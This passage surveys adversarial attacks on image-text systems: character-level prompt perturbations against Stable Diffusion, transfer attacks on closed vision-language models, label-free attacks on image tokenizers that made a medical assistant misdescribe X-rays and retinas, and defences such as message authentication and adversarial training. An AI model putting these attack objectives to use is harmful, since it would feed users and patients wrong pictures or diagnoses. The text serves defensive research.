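The semantic loss compares an image with a text, and an attacker can also change the text. Stable Diffusion v1.4 passes the user's prompt through CLIP's text encoder and uses the output to guide denoising. If a small change to the prompt moves that output far enough, the model generates an image of something else.

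Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, appended five characters to a prompt $t$ and chose them to minimise

$$\cos(e_t, e_{t'})$$

where $t'$ is the altered prompt. They needed only the text encoder, so the search never had to generate an image.

Characters are discrete, so they pose the same difficulty as a codebook. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to a token's vector, but the attacker has to replace the token with a different one. Zhuang's group compared a version of PGD that chooses among candidate tokens with two searches that don't use gradients. Greedy search picks the characters that lower the cosine similarity most. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates and alters them at random over many rounds. The group measured the CLIP score between the original prompt and the generated pictures,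 averaged over 20 prompts with ten pictures each.

| Five added characters | CLIP score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.277 |
| Random | 0.271 |
| Greedy search | 0.255 |
| PGD | 0.226 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.203 |

Random characters have little effect, so the drop depends on which characters the search finds. A more selective version of the attack removes one object from the picture. It compares the embeddings of sentences with and without a phrase such as "and a young man", finds the coordinates that consistently change, and computes cosine similarity on those coordinates only. Adding "-08" to "A snake and a young man" removed the man and kept the snake.

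*CAHS-Attack*, by Xia, Dai and colleagues (2025), first uses a genetic algorithm to replace three characters inside the prompt. A tree search then builds a three-character ending, one character at a time, trying random completions of each partial ending to choose which to extend. For prompts of the form "A photo of" plus a class name, the cosine similarity between the original and altered prompts fell to 0.185, compared with 0.522 for the best earlier method they tested. The CLIP score of the generated pictures fell from 0.279 to 0.149. On long prompts, where other words repeat some of the information, the score fell only from 0.318 to 0.253.

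Replacing characters inside the prompt accounts for most of the gain. On short prompts, the genetic algorithm alone lowered the CLIP score to 0.163, while the tree search alone lowered it only to 0.259. A short prompt has one informative word, and replacing letters in it can make it unreadable, as in the paper's example "bic)cle". Zhuang's attack leaves every original word intact, so the two attacks don't make comparable changes to the prompt. Xia and colleagues don't report a baseline of random misspellings, which would show how much of the effect requires a search.

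In both studies, the altered prompt makes the generator give its user the wrong picture. The user would normally see the odd characters, so the attacker must either alter the prompt after the user has typed it or persuade the user to paste it in. Both studies used only Stable Diffusion v1.4, so they don't show how well the attack works on a generator with a different text encoder.

### CLIP as a stand-in for a closed model

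A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. Companies that offer these models usually keep the weights secret, so attackers use transfer attacks, in which they optimise a picture against several public CLIP models.

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack. At each step, M-Attack takes a random crop of the altered picture, resizes it, and moves the crop's embeddings towards those of a target image. The random crops serve much the same purpose as in the TiTok loop. Because the target is an image, the gradient doesn't have to point across the modality gap.

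In March 2025, Li and colleagues reported that their method, M-Attack, succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Later tests by other groups found much lower rates. In *SGHA-Attack* (2026), M-Attack changed the output of UniDiffuser, an open model, 73.3% of the time but produced the intended target only 23.1% of the time. Against other models in the same comparison, its targeted success rate was as low as 4.4%.

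In *REDPHYS*, Lou, Zheng and Zhao (2026) tested 12 attacks on 13 newer models with 832 questions about physical scenes, such as what a vehicle will do next. One of the attacks, FOA-Attack, also uses CLIP ensembles, but its loss is based on optimal transport, which measures the least total movement needed to turn one set of features into another. As an unoptimised baseline, they blended the original picture with the target image. The table shows how often the models answered wrongly.

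| Model | No attack | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | Plain blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 31.5% | 43.2% | 45.4% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 31.7% | 44.9% | 47.4% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 28.3% | 48.1% | 47.2% | 44.1% |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | 32.8% | 44.6% | 46.9% | 42.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 31.7% | 43.9% | 48.0% | 43.0% |
| Average of all 13 | 32.9% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 44.8% |

Lou and colleagues call the attack columns success rates, but these appear to include questions that the models would have got wrong without an attack. One weak attack that changes only parts of the picture has an average success rate of 33.0%, almost exactly the error rate without an attack. If so, M-Attack adds about 13 percentage points to the error rate, FOA-Attack about 15 and plain blending 12. The optimised attacks are harder to notice than blending, which changes the picture visibly, but they cause hardly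 more errors.

These figures are consistent with the 90% from 2025 because the tasks differ. Many of the targets in the 2026 test differ from the original scene only in a detail, such as the direction in which a robot's gripper moves. CLIP represents such relations poorly, so its embeddings of the two pictures are probably close together and the gradient provides little information about how to change the image. The best attack that stayed within the pixel limit, Chain-of-Attack, caused wrong answers 54.6% of the time. It repeatedly generates a new caption for the altered picture and uses the caption alongside the image in the optimisation.

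### Attacking a tokenizer through its encoder

An attacker who can't rewrite the codes in transit but can supply a picture has to work through the tokenizer's encoder. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, do this by moving the encoder's outputs $h_i$, before quantisation, as far as possible from where they started:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \sum_i \|h_i(x + \delta) - h_i(x)\|_2^2$$

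This attack requires no labels and no knowledge of the model that will use the codes. On ten easy ImageNet classes, pixel changes of at most 2/255 reduced the accuracy of a classifier built on the tokenizer UniTok from 99.2% to 7.1%. The accuracy of a classifier built on a TiTok version with 128 codes fell only from 93.6% to 70.5%, but an attack that used labels and the classifier's gradients reduced it to 2.6%.

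The attack can also target a chosen picture by minimising the distance to that picture's latents. After a photograph of a train was changed by at most 4/255, a language model that takes UniTok's codes as input described a panda in a zoo. Kos and colleagues used the same idea in 2017 to match a kitten's latent to that of another image. In Bhagwatkar's examples, the decoded image also moved visibly towards the target. An attack on the classifier's label changed the label but left the decoded image looking like the original.

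Bhagwatkar and colleagues also counted how many of TiTok's 128 codes changed. With a limit of 4/255, successful attacks on the larger of two models changed 127.0 codes on average, and failed ones changed 126.0. The number of changed codes is therefore almost useless for telling whether an attack worked.

In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) attacked four tokenizers using chest X-rays, photographs of retinas and photographs of skin lesions. They diagnosed each image with two classifiers, one applied to the decoded image and the other directly to the quantised vectors. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the classifier ranks every pair the wrong way round.

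Two of their attacks need no labels and push each latent towards the nearest boundary where its code would change. The objective of one stops improving once the code has changed, while the other keeps pushing the latent further. A third attack uses labels and the gradients of the classifier applied to the decoded image. The table gives the results for MedITok, a tokenizer trained on medical images, with a perturbation limit of 2/255.

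| Attack | Codes changed | Distance moved | AUC, decoded image | AUC, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0.954 | 0.919 |
| Stops after the boundary | 99.3% | 21.6 | 0.951 | 0.868 |
| Keeps pushing | 98.6% | 50.2 | 0.923 | 0.239 |
| With labels | 81.3% | Not reported | 0.000 | 0.744 |

Two attacks can change the same number of codes but have very different effects. Suppose a codebook has entries at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, and a latent starts at 0. Moving the latent to 0.6 selects the entry at 1, and moving it to 9.6 selects the entry at 10. Both moves change one code, but the second gives the next model a number ten times as far from the original.

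Loughzali and colleagues then ran the two label-free attacks on LLaVA-Med, a medical vision-language model that uses MedITok's encoder. They asked the model what kind of image it was given and which part of the body the image showed, and kept the 99 cases that it answered correctly without an attack. Each cell gives the result for the attack that keeps pushing, followed by the result for the one that stops.

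| Pixel limit | Codes changed | Distance moved | Answers still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 98.7% / 99.5% | 50.6 / 24.9 | 59% / 96% |
| 4/255 | 99.8% / 99.9% | 65.1 / 32.2 | 13% / 97% |
| 8/255 | 100% / 100% | 71.3 / 38.6 | 1% / 98% |

Nearly all answers survived up to a distance of 38.6, and answers became steadily less reliable from 50.6 upwards. The share of changed codes stayed close to 100% throughout. At the largest limit, the attack that keeps pushing also made the model report diabetic eye disease in all seven healthy retinas that it had previously judged correctly. The samples are small and come from one model, but the effect is large.

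The direction in which an attack moves the latents must matter as well as the distance, as one would expect when a decoder has high gain in some directions and low gain in others. On LlamaGen's VQ-16, a tokenizer with a single codebook, the attack that keeps pushing moved the latents twice as far as the one that stops, yet the AUC from the codes only fell from 0.864 to 0.836. On MedITok, the attack with labels changed the fewest codes but did by far the most damage to diagnosis from the decoded image.

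### What this suggests about the decoder's input

For an attack like TTA-LM, these results suggest that the number of changed codes is a poor measure of how much the picture has changed. An attacker could replace all 32 of TiTok's codes with close neighbours and leave much the same picture, or replace a few with distant entries and change it greatly. The decoded medical images are consistent with this. At 8/255, their LPIPS distance from the originals averaged 0.163 for the attack that stops and 0.472 for the one that continues, although both change nearly all of MedITok's codes.

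The experiments don't show how far an attacker has to move a decoder's input to make the decoder produce a picture of a tiger. Loughzali's attacks change pixels within a small limit, so they can reach only the latents that the encoder produces for slightly altered pictures, whereas TTA-LM's attacker can choose any codes. In the medical tests, any wrong diagnosis or answer also counted as damage, and causing one is much easier than producing a particular new subject. Moving the codes a long way in a random direction mostly gives a distorted picture, as Xi and Zhu found when they added noise to latents.

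Bhagwatkar's targeted attack comes closer to TTA-LM because it moved the decoded image towards a picture the attacker had chosen. However, it did so by copying that picture's latents and used neither a sentence nor a CLIP loss. The evidence is a handful of examples from one tokenizer.

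## Defences and what they can stop

The published defences for CLIP and for tokenizers deal with images altered before encoding. TTA-LM, the gradient attack by Xi and Zhu, alters the latent in transit. Of the defences in the table, only an ordinary message authentication tag reliably stops it.

| Defence | What it protects | Effect on TTA-LM | Effect on a picture altered before encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
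| Message tag | Transmitted bits | Stops it unless the attacker has the key | None |
| Test of latent statistics | Receiver | May catch a careless attacker | May catch some |
| Decoding and re-encoding | Receiver | May catch a careless attacker | Probably little |
| Second image–text model | Decisions based on CLIP scores | Catches pictures that fool only CLIP | Catches pictures that fool only CLIP |
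| Hardened CLIP | Systems that use that model | None | Fewer errors from small pixel changes |
| Hardened tokenizer encoder | Codes that the encoder produces | None | Fewer errors from small pixel changes |

### Message authentication

To authenticate a latent $z$, the sender computes a short number called a tag from the latent, a counter $c$ and a secret key $K$ that only the sender and receiver have:

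$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_K(c, z)$$

The receiver recomputes the tag from the latent it received. If even one bit has changed, the two tags almost certainly differ, and the receiver rejects the message. The check compares only the tags, so a natural-looking decoded tiger or ordinary latent statistics don't help an altered latent pass.

An attacker who knows the algorithm but not the key can do little better than guess the tag. The 5G security standard from the mobile network standards body 3GPP (2026) uses 32-bit tags, so a guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Such a tag would make TiTok's 384-bit latent about 8% longer. The counter prevents an attacker from replaying a recorded valid picture of an empty courtyard. For signalling messages, 3GPP's *6.5 RRC security mechanisms* requires the receiver to accept each counter value only once.

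Encryption without a tag gives weaker protection. It stops the attacker from reading the latent, which TTA-LM needs as its starting point, but the attacker may still be able to change it. Many ciphers, including those in 5G, combine each message bit with a secret key bit. If the message is 1010 and the key bits are 0110, the sender transmits 1100, with a 1 wherever the two differ. An attacker who knows the message and wants the receiver to get 0011 flips the first and last transmitted bits, which gives 0101. The receiver decrypts this to 0011, although the attacker never learned the key. This works if the sender is forwarding a public picture that the attacker can recognise and encode. Without that knowledge, flipping bits selects arbitrary codes and probably gives a distorted picture.

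A valid tag only shows that the latent came unaltered from someone with the key. Malware on the sender's phone could encode a photograph of a tiger and have the phone compute a valid tag for it. A tag also doesn't protect against the kitten picture from Kos and colleagues, because the sender encodes it willingly. A relay that only forwards messages can't forge a tag, but a dishonest relay with the key can compute a valid one for any latent. An attacker who can't replace the picture can still block it, or damage it so that the receiver discards it.

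Tags also work better on digital semantic links than on analog ones. In an analog system, channel noise slightly changes every value, so a tag computed from the exact values would fail for every picture. A digital system can use tags, but a single uncorrected bit error then makes the receiver reject a latent that might have decoded almost perfectly. The system must either correct or resend more data, or lose some of the error tolerance that makes semantic communication attractive.

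### What mobile networks require

4G and 5G both require tags on nearly all signalling messages, which control the connection. The rules are looser for user data, which would include a latent. The 4G standard originally prohibited integrity protection for ordinary user data on the radio link. *Secure Integration of 5G in Industrial Networks*, a 2024 review, describes how researchers exploited this to manipulate 4G traffic with software-defined radios and open-source software. A draft 3GPP change request cites such attacks as the reason for changing the rule's "shall not" to "may". Under the current 4G rules, phones must support integrity protection for user data, base stations may support it, and its use is optional.

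5G had the protection from its first version, Release 15, though at a reduced data rate. According to Ericsson (2022), a network equipment maker, Release 16 made support at the full data rate mandatory, and Release 17 brought the protection to 4G. The current 5G standard requires both phones and base stations to support the protection, but 3GPP still makes its use optional because it enlarges packets and requires more processing. If the network marks a session as requiring protection, the protection covers all the session's data channels, according to School of Specs' *38.300v19.3.0*. If a packet then fails the check, the receiver discards it and reports the failure, as in the 4G procedure in iTecSpec's *7.3.4 PDCP integrity protection*.

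Optional security controls may well be off in a 5G network. *Evaluation of Security-Induced Latency on 5G RAN Interfaces and User Plane Communication* (Michaelides, Lapawa and colleagues, 2026) cites an equipment manufacturer who said that traditional 5G networks typically don't use these controls, for bandwidth and performance reasons. The manufacturer said that networks that split the base station into parts at different sites almost always do use them. This is one unnamed company's account, so it can't show how common unprotected links are.

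The researchers also measured one link inside a split base station, where encryption and authentication together added about 120 microseconds to a round trip. That delay matters for an industrial robot that needs an answer within a millisecond, but much less for the image-transmission design that Ma and colleagues reviewed, which takes at least 27 milliseconds per picture.

Even when the protection is on, it covers only part of the route. A draft 3GPP study describes the protection's purpose as detecting changes made between the phone and the network operator, so someone who controls a server further along the route could still alter the latent. An application can detect those changes too, whatever the operator's settings, by adding a tag that only the final receiver checks, as secure web connections do.

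Xi and Zhu observe that current semantic communication frameworks cannot verify a latent's integrity or origin. The defences they review mostly have other aims, such as hiding the content from eavesdroppers or making the codec harder to copy. One exception is a design by Lin and colleagues that records changes to the data on a blockchain and uses cryptographic proofs to tell authentic data from adversarial data. Xi and Zhu call for lightweight cryptographic mechanisms made for latents. This seems unnecessary for a digital link, because an ordinary authentication tag works on any string of bits and takes very little computation compared with running the decoder. A new method would be useful for analog links.

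### Checks on the latent and the picture

A receiver without a shared key can only look for signs of tampering in the latent itself. To check a single message, it would need a model of ordinary code sequences that flags improbable ones. Counting how often each code occurs doesn't help much, because a TiTok message has only 32 codes from a list of 4,096, so most codes appear once or not at all.

Such a test would need a very low false-alarm rate. If one message in 100,000 is an attack and the test wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every attack.

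Another check decodes the latent, encodes the resulting picture, and measures how far the new latent is from the one that arrived:

$$r(z') = \|f(g(z')) - z'\|$$

Here $f$ is the encoder and $g$ is the decoder. Suppose codes 7 and 8 decode to almost the same patch of fur, and the encoder always chooses 7. If a message contains code 8, decoding and re-encoding it gives code 7, which suggests that the encoder didn't produce the message. Compression loses information, so ordinary latents also change somewhat, and the receiver has to learn how much change is normal. The distance between the original and re-encoded latents is a better measure than the number of changed codes, which was nearly useless in the attacks on tokenizers.

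The attacker can run the same check before sending. In the example, they would replace code 8 with code 7 and get almost the same picture. More generally, they can send $f(g(z'))$ instead of $z'$, and repeat the cycle until the latent hardly changes, as long as the picture still shows a tiger. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of either check against TTA-LM.

The receiver can use a second image–text model to check the decoded picture rather than the latent. The receiver doesn't know the attacker's target sentence, but can use both CLIP and SigLIP to classify the picture from the same list of labels. If CLIP's top label is "tiger" and SigLIP's is "dog", the picture may exploit a quirk of CLIP, as in the FuseDream example where the picture still showed a dog. If the latent really decodes to a tiger, both models correctly label it "tiger", but no image–text model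 can determine whether the claimed sender sent it.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* gives some evidence on combining two models. Its example is a pornography detector that LAION, a publisher of large image datasets, used to filter its data. The attacker changed each pixel by at most 8/255 to move a picture's embedding towards those of images in the opposite class. The table gives the share of pictures each detector classified correctly.

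| Detector | Safe, no attack | Unsafe, no attack | Safe, attacked | Unsafe, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 98.2% | 99.6% | 13.1% | 28.2% |
| Ordinary CLIP | 95.4% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Adversarially trained CLIP | 92.2% | 98.4% | 56.4% | 82.8% |
| LAION's detector and adversarially trained CLIP | 89.6% | 99.8% | 9.3% | 91.0% |

Using the two models together is good at keeping unsafe pictures out, but it wrongly flags most safe pictures that an attacker has altered. This would follow if an alarm from either model is enough to flag a picture. The attacker didn't know the classifier on top of LAION's CLIP embeddings. An attack that used knowledge of this classifier got every unsafe picture past LAION's detector.

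All these checks have trouble with the simplest attack, which is to send the latent of a real tiger photograph. A check that rejected that latent would also reject a tiger photograph from the real sender.

### Hardened CLIP models

Adversarial training, which Ganz and Elad used to improve CLIP's gradients, can also serve as a defence. It chooses the image encoder's weights $\theta$ so that even the worst small pixel change $\delta$ does little damage:

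$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,t)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left(1 - \cos(e_{x+\delta},\, e_t)\right)\right]$$

The text $t$ is usually a fixed sentence such as "A photo of a dog". Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, found that attacks on one such sentence often don't lower the score for other descriptions. They altered photographs from six animal classes, which lowered the ordinary CLIP score every time. When they used fuller descriptions from a language model, only 64.8% of the scores fell. With a score that also compares patches of the image with those descriptions, 28.6% fell.

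The SAFT defence trains the model on attacks that target several descriptions of a class at once. A language model writes descriptions of each class, and SAFT keeps the five whose CLIP embeddings are closest to that of the class name. This removes descriptions with invented details, such as a dog with wings. Each attack during training lowers the image's average similarity to the five descriptions.

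Zhang's group trained the models on one set of photographs and tested them on 15 others, with pixel changes of at most 1/255. The table compares SAFT with ordinary CLIP and three earlier methods. TeCoA uses one fixed sentence per class, FARE keeps the embeddings of altered images close to the original model's, and TGA-ZSR uses the text to guide the encoder's attention within the image. AutoAttack combines several attacks and is usually a harder test than PGD.

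| Model | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, further trained on unaltered images | 52.7% | 6.6% | – |
| TeCoA | 43.1% | 26.0% | 23.6% |
| FARE | 58.7% | 17.9% | – |
| TGA-ZSR | 54.6% | 31.5% | 28.9% |
| SAFT | 55.3% | 35.4% | 30.1% |

SAFT's lead over TGA-ZSR shrinks from 3.9 points under PGD to 1.2 under AutoAttack, so the richer descriptions help only a little against the harder test. SAFT still gets about 70% of the pictures wrong under AutoAttack, even though 1/255 is a very small change.

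Adversarial training can also improve accuracy on unaltered images. In a test of which of two pictures people find more similar to a third, it raised one CLIP model's accuracy from 87.2% to 92.3%. When the images were altered by up to 4/255, it raised accuracy from zero to 81.9%. A receiver could use such a model to compare each new frame from a fixed camera with an earlier frame it trusts. If a tiger suddenly appeared in the courtyard, the comparison would raise an alarm whether the tiger was real or forged.

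Replacing the receiver's CLIP doesn't hinder TTA-LM. The attacker computes the gradient with their own copy of CLIP, and the receiver uses only the decoder to produce the picture, so the replacement changes neither the attacker's loss nor the receiver's output. It helps only if the receiver also uses CLIP for something else, such as search or filtering.

Several hardened models are public, so the attacker can also download one and use it to compute the loss. Its clearer gradients may improve the attack, but probably not by much when a decoder already constrains the image. In Ganz and Elad's test with VQGAN, the match with the text improved only slightly.

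### Hardened tokenizers

Bhagwatkar and colleagues applied adversarial training to the encoders of TiTok and UniTok, using their own attack on the encoder's outputs. Each encoder is trained to match its outputs for altered images to the original encoder's outputs for the unaltered ones. The training doesn't require labels, and the new encoder can replace the old one without retraining the models that use its codes.

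The table shows average accuracy with encoders that the group trained to resist pixel changes of up to 8/255. The attacks changed pixels by at most 4/255 and used gradients through the whole system, including the hardened encoder.

| Task | Original, no attack | Original, attacked | Hardened, no attack | Hardened, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiTok, classification and retrieval | 77.3% | 0.6% | 72.2% | 38.3% |
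| UniTok, classification | 84.1% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 50.1% |
| UniTok, questions about images | 66.9% | 6.4% | 59.1% | 39.4% |

The hardened encoders lose 5 to 8 points on unaltered images and gain 33 to 50 points under attack. They also resisted the example attack that had made a language model describe a train as a panda.

The group left the codebook and decoder unchanged. An attacker who writes codes directly into the message bypasses the encoder, so TTA-LM would produce exactly the same picture as before. Hardening the decoder wouldn't solve this either, because a useful decoder has to turn the codes of a real tiger photograph into a picture of a tiger, and it would do the same if an attacker supplied those codes.

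Loughzali and colleagues tested six defences on medical images. The first adds random noise to the pixels before encoding. The second, stochastic quantisation smoothing, adds noise at the quantiser, repeats the quantisation and takes a majority vote. The third trains the encoder to give altered images the same codes as the originals, and the fourth trains the decoder to produce plausible images from attacked codes. The last two combine encoder training with either smoothing or decoder training.

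The table shows results for MedITok against the label-free attack that keeps pushing the latents, with a limit of 8/255. The first column gives the AUC of a classifier applied to the decoded image, and the second gives the AUC of one applied to the codes. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

| Defence | AUC, decoded image | AUC, codes |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.947 | 0.913 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.697 | 0.104 |
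| Pixel noise | 0.889 | 0.828 |
| Smoothing | 0.719 | 0.105 |
| Encoder training | 0.720 | 0.125 |
| Decoder training | 0.869 | 0.104 |
| Encoder and decoder training | 0.870 | 0.125 |

Combining encoder training with smoothing hardly changed the result for the codes. Decoder training helps the decoded image but can't help a classifier that reads the codes directly. Pixel noise worked well for both the codes and the decoded image on this tokenizer and on UniTok, but had almost no effect on the other two tokenizers. None of the six defences repaired every failure.

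### Attacks that take the defence into account

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and optimises against it. A defence that has not been tested this way can look strong merely because it blocks one particular attack or makes the gradient useless.

Loughzali's group attacked the three versions that had a trained encoder, a trained decoder or both, using the straight-through estimator to get a gradient through the quantiser. The AUC from decoded images had been between 0.858 and 0.996 in the earlier tests, but it fell to about zero for every tokenizer except FSQ. FSQ, which rounds numbers instead of using a learned codebook, kept part of its accuracy on two of the three sets of images. Smoothing's score also fell to zero on all four tokenizers against the attack that uses labels.

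Encoder training did much better in Bhagwatkar's experiments, which also used gradients through the quantiser. More training is a likely reason. Bhagwatkar's group used the full ImageNet collection and computed new attacks at every step, while Loughzali's used 128 images and attacks stored in advance. The medical results are therefore better evidence that light training is not enough than that encoder training fails in general.

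Pixel noise should also be tested against an attacker who adapts to it. The attacker can average the gradient over many random draws of the noise, as the CLIP loop averages over random crops, and look for a change that still works under most draws.

Smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee that no pixel change below a certain size can alter the result, even against adaptive attackers. The guarantee does not ensure that the result is correct. On two of the datasets, FSQ with smoothing met the guarantee for at least 98% of images, but its accuracy was exactly 50%, no better than guessing.

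For the checks on latents, an adaptive version of TTA-LM would add the receiver's tests to its loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = 1 - \cos(e_{g(z)}, e_t) + \lambda\, r(z) - \mu \log p(z)$$

Here $r$ is the re-encoding distance, $p$ is the probability under a model of ordinary latents, and the weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how hard the attacker tries to pass each test. A fair evaluation would fix the share of ordinary messages that the receiver may wrongly reject, then count how many of the attacker's latents pass and still make people see a tiger. The attacker can't add a message tag to this loss, because computing the tag requires the secret key.
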